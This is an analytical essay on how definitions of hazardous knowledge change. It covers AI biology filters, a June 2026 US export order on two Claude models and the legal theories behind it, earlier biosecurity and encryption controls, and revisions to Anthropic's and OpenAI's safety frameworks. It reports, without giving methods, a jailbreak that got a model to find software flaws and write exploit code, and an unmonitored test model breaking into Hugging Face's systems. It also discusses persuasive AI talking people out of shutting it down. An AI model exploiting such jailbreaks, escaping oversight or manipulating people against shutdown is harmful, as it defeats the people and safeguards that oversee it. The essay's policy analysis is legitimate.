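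In another case, the classifier blocked a grant application to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application described civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute, which made Anthropic more suspicious. A third user had Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the project aimed to weaken the virus. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes, and the classifier also allowed most of that work.

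Anthropic banned the accounts but wrote that it did not claim the scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions, countries and some technical details because identifying the scientists could put them at risk. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that the company's uncertainty about their aims was part of the reason. Withholding this information seems fair to the scientists, who might be innocent, but it prevents outside experts from checking whether Anthropic read the research correctly. The scientists also can't easily reply in public to an account that doesn't name them.

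Banned biologists had the same formal recourse as any other banned user. Anthropic lets banned users log in to their accounts and fill in a form, and its safeguards staff can then look into the case. Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals, so about 11% of appeals succeeded. In the previous six months, the company reversed 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, or about 3% (Anthropic, 2026). The higher rate could mean that reviewers had become more careful or that the company was banning more people by mistake. The totals cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how biologists fared.

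An appeal would probably not have helped the five researchers, even if their science was harmless. All of them had reached Claude from regions that Anthropic doesn't serve, or through services that hid users' locations. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic said the ban was for breaching its regional policy. A scientist could prove that her toxin research was meant to produce a painkiller and still lose her appeal because Anthropic doesn't serve her region. The operator of the service behind the chikungunya application regained access within days of the ban without using the appeal form.

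## The June 2026 export order on two Claude models

In June 2026 the US government restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models by treating the use of a model as receiving an export. The order lasted 18 days, and by the time it ended, the export control dispute had changed which questions Anthropic's filter blocked.

### From the first letter to the withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable before its release and had approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

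Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The researchers had used it to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

On the evening of Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered a customer in Toronto, a foreign student in Ohio and Anthropic's foreign staff.

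Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Americans lost access too, although the letter didn't restrict them. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, also lost access.

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's main terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of organisations "at any time".

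Fable stayed off, even though it had more safeguards than Mythos. This makes some sense if officials were mainly worried about who got access, since the annex named particular organisations, while anyone could sign up for Fable.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable came back the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists further commitments, including early government access to some new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

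The company also worked closely with the government to train a new safety classifier. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The export order therefore affected programmers whose debugging questions went to a weaker model in July.

### How an "is informed" letter works

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that such a letter lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a specific company, confidentially and in writing, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without public comment. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, notes that the bureau has used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

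An entry on the control list binds everyone who has the item, whereas a letter binds only the company that receives it. A letter can be sensible when, for example, a chip maker doesn't know that a customer works for a foreign army and officials who do know don't want to announce it. But the letter to Anthropic covered a service rather than a physical product, and it applied to every foreigner rather than a suspect buyer.

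Lutnick cited two provisions. One, section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for fearing this. But no one had used this ground before to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

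A ban on users who admit to being in China would stop very few spies, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in Toronto under a false name. That is a good argument for giving the bureau the power to issue an order this broad, but it doesn't show that a regulation about certain countries already grants that power.

The other provision, from the Export Control Reform Act, allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this provision. The same section sets out a process for identifying such technologies, with public notice and consultation among departments. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they also asked what would persuade him to lift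 the order, who would decide, and whether other companies' models had the same abilities.

The department could have replied that an interim control is meant to take effect before the full process is complete. That is a natural reading of "interim", but it assumes the full process will follow, and Lutnick withdrew the order long before that process could have finished.

### Whether using a model counts as receiving it

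The larger legal question was whether Anthropic had been exporting anything. Sending Fable's weights, the numbers that make up the model, to a foreign laboratory would have been an export of technology on most readings of the law. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use Fable. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

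To restrict ordinary users, the department had to treat access to the model as an export. For users inside the United States, the deemed export rule applies only if there is a "release" of technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that potential access is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable user types a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or source code.

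For users abroad, the main precedents are advisory opinions on cloud computing that the bureau issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have relied on since. The law firm Wiley summarises the bureau's position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company could host software on an American server and let foreigners use it, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Using Fable through a website fits that description closely.

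In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate foreign remote access to controlled American technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau lacked this power. The bill is weaker evidence than the bureau's own opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to clarify a power an agency already has.

The government's best argument involves distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models. If someone can reproduce much of what a model can do from enough of its answers, then giving people access to it looks rather like releasing the technology slowly.

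Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read. Giving a foreigner in the United States a copy of object code is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison helps only with people inside the country, because sending object code abroad is an export. A simpler reply is that distillation takes an enormous number of questions, which might justify limits on bulk use but is a poor reason to stop a Canadian programmer from asking a single question.

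Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software. This seems less promising, since the public could use Fable but couldn't obtain or share a copy.

### When the answer is the export

Another way to apply export law to AI is to treat a model's answer as the controlled technology. This avoids the dispute about release, because the user plainly receives the answer. Rozenshtein thinks the government was trying to control dangerous answers, such as those that would help an adversary carry out cyberattacks.

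The theory doesn't fit the June order well. Lutnick's letter named two models but didn't specify a category of answer or any listed item that the answers would help someone make. It also stopped foreigners from asking Fable even harmless questions. But if the theory is right, it already applies, even without a letter, to every AI company whose model can produce controlled information.

Just Security argues that it is right, because the legal definitions depend on what information is for, not on who or what produced it. The Law Reform Institute, working with a specialist in the State Department's rules, asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of arms, without any jailbreak. Every model gave information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The testers didn't build anything to check the answers. Their accuracy matters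 legally as well as practically, since a radar design that doesn't work is arguably not information "required" to make a radar.

On this view, the exporter is the company that runs the model, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards apply. A company can face civil penalties for an unlicensed export even if it didn't intend one, so a jailbreak would not automatically excuse it.

Before each answer, the developer would have to work out the user's nationality and location, whether the information is required for a listed item, and whether someone has already published it. Human specialists can spend hours on a single classification. If the virologist, an American, asks Fable for a plan to build an altered strain of bird flu, the reply needs no licence, but it might if a visiting South African colleague makes the same request. Anthropic's shutdown in June showed that companies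 are far from being able to tell users apart by nationality.

Just Security describes the result as a trilemma. Developers can't classify answers reliably, can't block everything near a controlled subject without ruining their products, and can't ignore the rules without risking penalties. The problem is easier inside a company, because an employer knows its staff and can log what they ask. For public models, Just Security wants the government to issue guidance that is strictest about the most sensitive technologies, allows for some failures, and accounts for what foreign models already offer.

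Even if courts accepted the theory, it would cover much less than a company's filter does, because published facts and routine laboratory methods would stay unrestricted.

### The published entry for model weights

The Commerce Department once had a list entry for advanced AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security added it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, as part of what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations and required a licence to export them anywhere in the world, according to JD Supra.

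Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to GAO, the congressional watchdog. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The bureau sent a draft of the formal repeal to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 removed the entry, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

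In June 2026, the published control list was therefore an out-of-date guide to the law. It included a licence requirement for model weights that nobody enforced and omitted the requirement that had just shut down Fable.

Enforcing the entry would not have solved the government's problem. A count of training operations does not measure how easily someone can get past a model's safeguards, and a control on weights does not stop ordinary users from asking the model questions. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could instead use its holding category, 0Y521, to publish the technical features that concern it, so that every developer could check its own models.

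### The security case, and a lawsuit that ended early

The government had a serious reason to act. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model with filters. If the filters had failed broadly, anyone with a subscription could have used those abilities.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, which Rozenshtein reports, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, the company refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort.

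Anthropic disputed the danger. It reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Anthropic also said that testers at the Commerce Department's own AI centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

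Officials may not have known that on June 12, and they couldn't be sure how much further the technique might go. A few days' pause while experts checked would be fairly easy to defend. The case for keeping Fable off for 18 days is weaker, at least on the public evidence. That evidence comes mostly from Anthropic, because Lutnick's letter named the feared recipients but didn't explain why these two models posed a risk.

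The lack of a stated standard also made a political motive hard to rule out. The Pentagon had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The administration reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking abilities.

The blacklisting at least went to court, where both sides had to argue their case in public. A judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In a separate case, a divided appeals panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

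No court ruled on the export order. Anthropic didn't sue over it, but one of its customers did, on June 23, in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. Legion is a California company that makes software for lawyers, and some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, which it said had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm.

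Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers law behind many US sanctions (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). It also said that no existing entry on the control list covers access to a cloud-hosted model, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports. Finally, it argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which the emergency powers law does not let the government restrict. This last argument looks weak because Lutnick had relied on the export statute, which has no such limit.

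Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Like the disputes over the hydrogen bomb article, Bernstein's encryption code and Fouchier's licence, the suit ended before a court settled the main question.

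That could easily happen again. A company that receives such a letter has the strongest grounds to sue, but it needs the department's goodwill and may get its product back sooner by negotiating. A customer has less to lose by suing, but the government can end the case at any time by lifting the order.

### Control by letter and control by list

The department imposed the controls within hours of contacting Anthropic and lifted them in less than three weeks. It could hardly have amended the control list and reversed the amendment that fast. A letter also lets officials act on a secret weakness without describing it. Publishing the details of Amazon's jailbreak on June 12 would have helped attackers use it.

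That is a reason to keep the method secret, but the department didn't publish its standard either. Nobody outside the government could tell how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify an order, or what a company had to do to get one lifted. Anthropic and several partners have since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. The government could publish criteria like these without explaining how any particular jailbreak works.

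On the day of the second letter, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would at first release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) links that decision to pressure created by the Anthropic order. Because OpenAI had received a request, there was no licence requirement for anyone to challenge.

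The appeals process was little better for Anthropic. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, but if the company had appealed against a refusal, the bureau's under secretary would have been reviewing a restriction imposed by his own boss. Anthropic's customers had no procedure at all. They knew about the order mainly because Anthropic announced it and reporters obtained copies of the letter, whereas another company might have withdrawn its product without saying why.

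The rule that repealed the model weights entry shows that the department can restrict remote use through a published rule. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than a stated amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule controls the chips rather than the act of using them remotely, so it avoids the argument about release. Existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence. The rule took effect before the public could comment, but it allows 60 days for comments and states its threshold, so companies that disagree with the threshold know what it is.

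Letters will probably remain useful in emergencies. Congress could make them expire after, say, 30 days unless the department publishes a rule. That wouldn't have forced an explanation in June, because Lutnick withdrew the order after 18 days. A duty to publish the standard once Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak would have forced one, and by then attackers would have had little to learn from it.

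## How the definitions change over time

A definition of hazardous knowledge may cover more next year than it does now, or less. Such a change is called drift, and there are four kinds:

- Widening: the definition covers more, as when the Commerce Department added the nerve toxin neosaxitoxin to its control list.
- Narrowing: the definition covers less.
- A change of form: for example, the government replaces a named list with an outcome criterion.
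- Reinterpretation: the text stays the same, but the people who apply it read it differently.

Reinterpretation is the hardest kind of change to notice. Between June 11 and June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department began to treat the use of an AI model as an export, although the wording of the export regulations stayed the same. Similarly, when Anthropic rewrote its biology filter that summer, biologists could ask many more questions, but the thresholds in the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not change.

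Rule-makers tend to describe any change as a lesson learned, but sometimes the old rule had just become inconvenient. To tell the difference, it helps to ask whether the rule-maker cited evidence, whether it announced the change, and whether the change relieved it of a burden. A company that quietly drops a rule just before the rule would have cost it money has probably not learned anything. But a burdensome rule can also be a bad rule, so the relief is a reason to look harder at the evidence, not proof that the change was self-serving.

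### From seven experiments to 15 agents and back

The American definition of dangerous biology research began as a list of experiments. In 2004 a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The committee named seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as making a vaccine ineffective or helping a pathogen spread or escape detection, and wanted experts to review such experiments before they began.

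The government set up an advisory board, as the committee had recommended, but adopted no general policy until March 2012, in the middle of the bird flu controversy. The 2012 policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) listed seven experimental effects, much like Fink's, and 15 agents and toxins, including highly pathogenic bird flu, Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. An experiment needed review only if it used one of the 15 and could be expected to have one of the seven effects. Reviewers then judged whether someone could directly misuse the results to do serious harm.

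The list of 15 agents made the policy much narrower than Fink's proposal and saved universities and agencies a great deal of reviewing, but the list went out of date. Scientists identified the MERS coronavirus in 2012 and the virus that causes COVID-19 in 2020, and the government never added either.

Officials added other rules to fill the gap. In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a review process for research that could create an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". Because the test was what the research could create, the process could cover a virus nobody had listed, but it applied only to research that the health department was considering funding.

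In May 2024 the government published a single policy to replace the earlier ones. It expanded the list from 15 agents to all select agents and many other dangerous pathogens, and increased the number of effects from seven to nine. It also added a second category, which covered any pathogen that an experiment might turn into a pandemic threat, whether or not the pathogen was listed. Institutions had a year to prepare. On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, the President ordered officials to replace it. The 2026 policy dropped the list of agents.

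Suppose a scientist wanted to make a bat coronavirus spread more easily between people. The 2012 policy didn't cover the experiment. From 2017 it would have needed a special review if the health department was funding it, and under the 2024 policy it would have needed one if any federal agency was. Since July 2026 no agency may fund it. The change in the form of the definitions matters less for the virologist who works on highly pathogenic bird flu, because her virus was on every list. The biggest change for her is the penalty, since the earlier policies allowed a risky experiment to go ahead with precautions.

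The 2024 expansion does well on the three questions. The advisory board had reviewed the older rules and recommended changes, the government gave a year's notice, and the new policy made more work for the agencies that had to apply it. The 2026 change is harder to judge. The White House announced it and argued that earlier oversight had been too weak, but it couldn't have known how well the 2024 policy worked, because the policy had not yet taken effect. The ban saved the government little money or effort, but politicians can also gain from looking strict, which a question about money and effort doesn't cover.

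### Encryption and hacking tools

Export controls have changed more slowly, and they have narrowed in both of their best-known disputes over software. Until 1996 the State Department controlled strong encryption as a munition. American companies often sold a strong version of a program at home and a weak one abroad, typically with keys only 40 bits long. By early 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley could break such a key in a few hours using the university's computers. The 40-bit limit then allowed almost no protection, which shows that the effect of a numerical limit can change even if nobody edits or reinterprets it.

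President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list in November 1996. In the same order, he stated that the government controlled encryption software because of what it could do, not because of any information it contained. This distinction was useful to the government's lawyers because Daniel Bernstein had won a ruling earlier that year that source code was speech. The order also barred public disclosure and court review of questions about which products were available abroad, although foreign competition was the industry's main argument for looser rules.

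The transfer loosened the controls very little. They narrowed much more in January 2000, when the department let companies export most retail encryption after a technical review. By then the controls were hurting American firms and failing to keep strong encryption from foreigners, who could get it elsewhere. The change relieved the government of lawsuits and lobbying, but good evidence also supported it.

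The other dispute began because companies had been selling spying software to repressive governments. In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools for creating and operating "intrusion software", as well as the technology for developing it. But a researcher who finds a flaw in someone's product often has to write a small piece of intrusion software to prove it. When the Commerce Department proposed a rule in May 2015 to apply the control, security researchers objected that they might need a licence to tell a foreign company how its own product could be hacked. A security firm might need one for a conversation between two of its own engineers if one was a foreigner. HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal uncertainty.

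The department received hundreds of comments, nearly all critical, and the United States renegotiated with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to report a flaw or respond to an attack. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. This is about the clearest case of learning in the export lists. People who knew the work explained publicly what was wrong with the wording, and the change mostly eased the burden on them, not on the officials. The department didn't have to ask for comments, and if it hadn't, the mistake would have become American law.

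### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The wording of its weapons thresholds changed a good deal in that time.

| Version | Whom the model helps | Weapons | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anyone | No type named in the threshold | Catastrophe, compared with the risk from search engines and textbooks |
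| 2.0, October 2024 | People with a basic technical background | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | No figure |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Also state programmes with moderate resources | The same | No figure |
| 3.0, February 2026 | People with a basic technical background; separately, groups such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | Chemical and biological | For the expert-backed teams, far beyond COVID-19 |
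| 3.3, May 2026 | The same first group; separately, a well-resourced team that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist | Chemical and biological | For the well-resourced team, COVID-19 or worse |

The early changes were mixed. Version 2.0 narrowed the threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help, because Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the level it first had in mind, didn't justify stronger safeguards. The new version also added a threshold for models that speed up AI research. It lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, on the grounds that frequent testing had left too little time for thorough testing. In the same update, Anthropic volunteered that its latest tests had been three days late. The longer interval was therefore convenient for the company, but its reason was plausible.

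Version 2.2 is more awkward because it made the standard for Anthropic's stricter "ASL-3" protections easier to meet in the same month that the company first switched them on. The change, which took effect on May 14, 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders, such as an employee skilled enough to steal a model, from the people those protections had to stop. Earlier, the policy had excluded only insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that weapons misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak than from theft, and that few employees could carry out a theft anyway. It published both the change and this reasoning.

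#### The nuclear threshold disappears

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the thresholds. Williams and Freund point out that the policy gave no explanation. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think AI was unlikely to lead to a catastrophe involving these weapons. That would be reasonable, since a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't supply. But without a stated reason, the change fails the question about evidence.

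Removing the threshold probably saved Anthropic little. The company had already built its nuclear classifier with the US government and could keep using it without the threshold. California's law also still covers nuclear and radiological weapons. A nuclear engineer who asks Claude about reactors may not have noticed any difference.

#### The end of the implied pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy mainly changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. As late as version 2.2, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't build them in time. Version 3.0 dropped that language and turned many of the stricter requirements into recommendations for the whole industry.

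Anthropic cited evidence for this, some of it about biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models fell short of the higher thresholds. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one, its own policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could have badly damaged the business. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the temptation to make them.

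This admission is unusually frank, and it supports both sides. Supporters can say that ruinous consequences for crossing a threshold distort the measurement, so softening them makes it more reliable. Critics can say that the company found a promise too hard to keep and dropped it. One commenter on Karnofsky's post reported hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Odysseus to the mast. The commenter called the change a meaningful breaking of a promise. Karnofsky had already said that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it couldn't.

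Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to prefer it. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they thought honesty was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The evidence supports some parts of the rewrite better than others. It shows that the thresholds were ambiguous, but ambiguity could equally be a reason for more caution. The argument against pausing depends on a forecast that less careful companies would take the lead, a situation that Anthropic acknowledged in the policy "has not yet arisen". The forecast may well be right, but it is weaker grounds than an observed event for revising the company's most expensive commitment.

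The threshold for automated AI research moved in the same direction. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for a year, so the company didn't invent it to get Opus 4.6 through. Still, the company replaced a threshold that the model was about to reach with one that it was nowhere near, and outsiders who had been tracking the first threshold lost that basis for comparison.

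#### The new wording for novel weapons

In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered any model that could "significantly help" an expert-backed team make and use a weapon far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In May, Anthropic widened the definition by lowering the required harm to that of COVID-19. It also narrowed the definition by requiring the model to stand in for a scarce specialist across the whole job, from designing the agent to spreading it, instead of just helping significantly.

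A model could therefore meet either version of the definition without meeting the other. A model that helped experts with a few difficult steps towards an unprecedented plague might have met the February wording but not the May wording. A model that could replace a leading virologist in a project to make a pathogen about as harmful as COVID-19 would meet only the May wording.

Anthropic explained the change in one line of the changelog, writing that the new text would "better track the threat model of concern". It cited no evidence there. The timing also invites suspicion, because the new wording took effect on May 26 and the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were a close call under the new wording, on June 9. The help Anthropic thought the model could give an expert team sounds a lot like the "significant help" in the February wording. But the February wording also required a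 weapon far worse than COVID-19, so nobody outside the company can say whether the model would have met it.

Convenience explains the change less well than it first appears to. Since version 3.0, crossing the threshold had meant applying filters to more kinds of request and sharing policy advice with governments, but it no longer implied a pause. Anthropic gave Fable the wider biology filter anyway, so the new wording let it avoid little except announcing that a model had crossed the threshold. The new wording is also more precise, and on balance it looks like an honest attempt to improve the definition. But Anthropic chose a poor time to make the change, two weeks before a major release, and did not explain it adequately in the one line it provided.

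### OpenAI and persuasion

OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. The company planned to score each model, before and after adding safeguards, in four tracked categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The framework also left room for "unknown unknowns". Each score could be low, medium, high or critical, and OpenAI couldn't release a model that remained above medium after safeguards.

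In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats, along with some kinds of autonomy, to its list for further research. It added AI self-improvement as a tracked category, kept only the high and critical levels, and dropped persuasion from its framework.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigns or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide answers and that persuasion didn't meet its new criteria for severe harm. Persuasion probably failed the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, since people can usually argue against propaganda.

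The blogger thezvi thinks this misses the worst case, as he writes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The 2023 framework had defined critical persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. A model that persuasive could also convince people that nothing was wrong and that they shouldn't switch it off, so the harm might be hard to reverse even if it built up slowly. This argument is strong for a hypothetical future model, but weaker against removing the milder levels, which mostly concerned ordinary political influence. Another critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thinks the removal was right for roughly that reason, but is still somewhat worried about manipulation and deception.

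Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium on persuasion. A rise of one level could therefore have blocked a release unless safeguards brought the score back down. The change removed this possible obstacle to release. When OpenAI announced it, the company gave reasons about how to classify the risk but cited no finding that persuasion was less dangerous than it had thought. The change may still have been correct. Fortune (2025) described experts as split on the update as a whole, with some praising the clearer categories.

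A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* brought the subject back as "harmful manipulation." The company can't drop the category as easily this time, because it comes from the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has no authority to change.

Some changes were less visible than this one. thezvi found the framework's own list of changes incomplete and warns readers not to rely on it. In 2023 OpenAI promised that qualified outsiders would audit its scores, but the 2025 version provides for outside evaluation only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company had ignored the earlier promise, which makes the new text "weaker but more honest". Anthropic's pause could be described in much the same way.

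OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI could therefore relax its requirements in response to another company's release without changing its written policy.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite of its framework, most of which still dated from December 2023, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's stricter safeguards to two events. A model it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its unreleased model Astra seemed close to the critical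 level for cybersecurity. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. It now required monitoring that added about 20% to computing costs for its most capable training runs. OpenAI cited specific failures, announced its response and took on a large new expense, so this change does better on the three questions than almost any other by an AI company.

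In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI rated Astra critical under the existing framework without waiting for the new text. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level.

### Years and weeks

| Definition | Main changes | Time between them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US biology policy | 2012, 2017, 2024, 2026 | Two to seven years |
| Encryption controls | 1996, 2000 | About three years |
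| Intrusion software | Agreed 2013, narrowed 2017, in force in the US 2022 | About four years each time |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | December 2023, April 2025, rewrite announced August 2026 | About 16 months |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Nine versions, September 2023 to July 2026 | Four weeks to 13 months |

Companies generally change their definitions faster than governments, especially for filters, which they can retrain in weeks. Governments can also act quickly. The 2014 funding pause took effect at once, and the June 2026 export order was issued and ended within 18 days. But governments take longer to write a lasting definition, mostly because they first consult other departments, other countries and sometimes the public.

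The speed of revision matters most when the first definition is bad. Anthropic took about two months to narrow Fable 5's biology filter. Security researchers waited four years for Wassenaar's members to correct the wording on intrusion software, and another four for the American version. A list that is updated slowly can also omit a new danger, as the DURC list omitted the COVID-19 virus throughout the pandemic.

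Rapid changes to the definitions mainly disadvantage people outside Anthropic. They had no time to comment on the May wording for novel weapons before it applied, because the company promises only to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect. For most smaller updates, Anthropic posts a marked-up copy showing every edit, which is more than many agencies do. Its version page lists no such copy for the two big rewrites, 2.0 and 3.0, where readers would find the changes hardest to spot.

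Frequent changes also make it hard to hold a company to its commitments. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, but a developer that expects its next model to cross a threshold can legally move the threshold first. It is similarly hard to tell whether models are becoming more dangerous, because "below the threshold" may refer to a different threshold in June than it did in February.

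A virologist's federal grant typically runs for three to five years. In that time, federal biology policy might change once, while Anthropic could revise its policy a dozen times and its classifiers even more often. If she designs a project around what Claude will help with today, she has no assurance that it will still help when the samples arrive.

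## Whether AI hazard lists need public legitimacy

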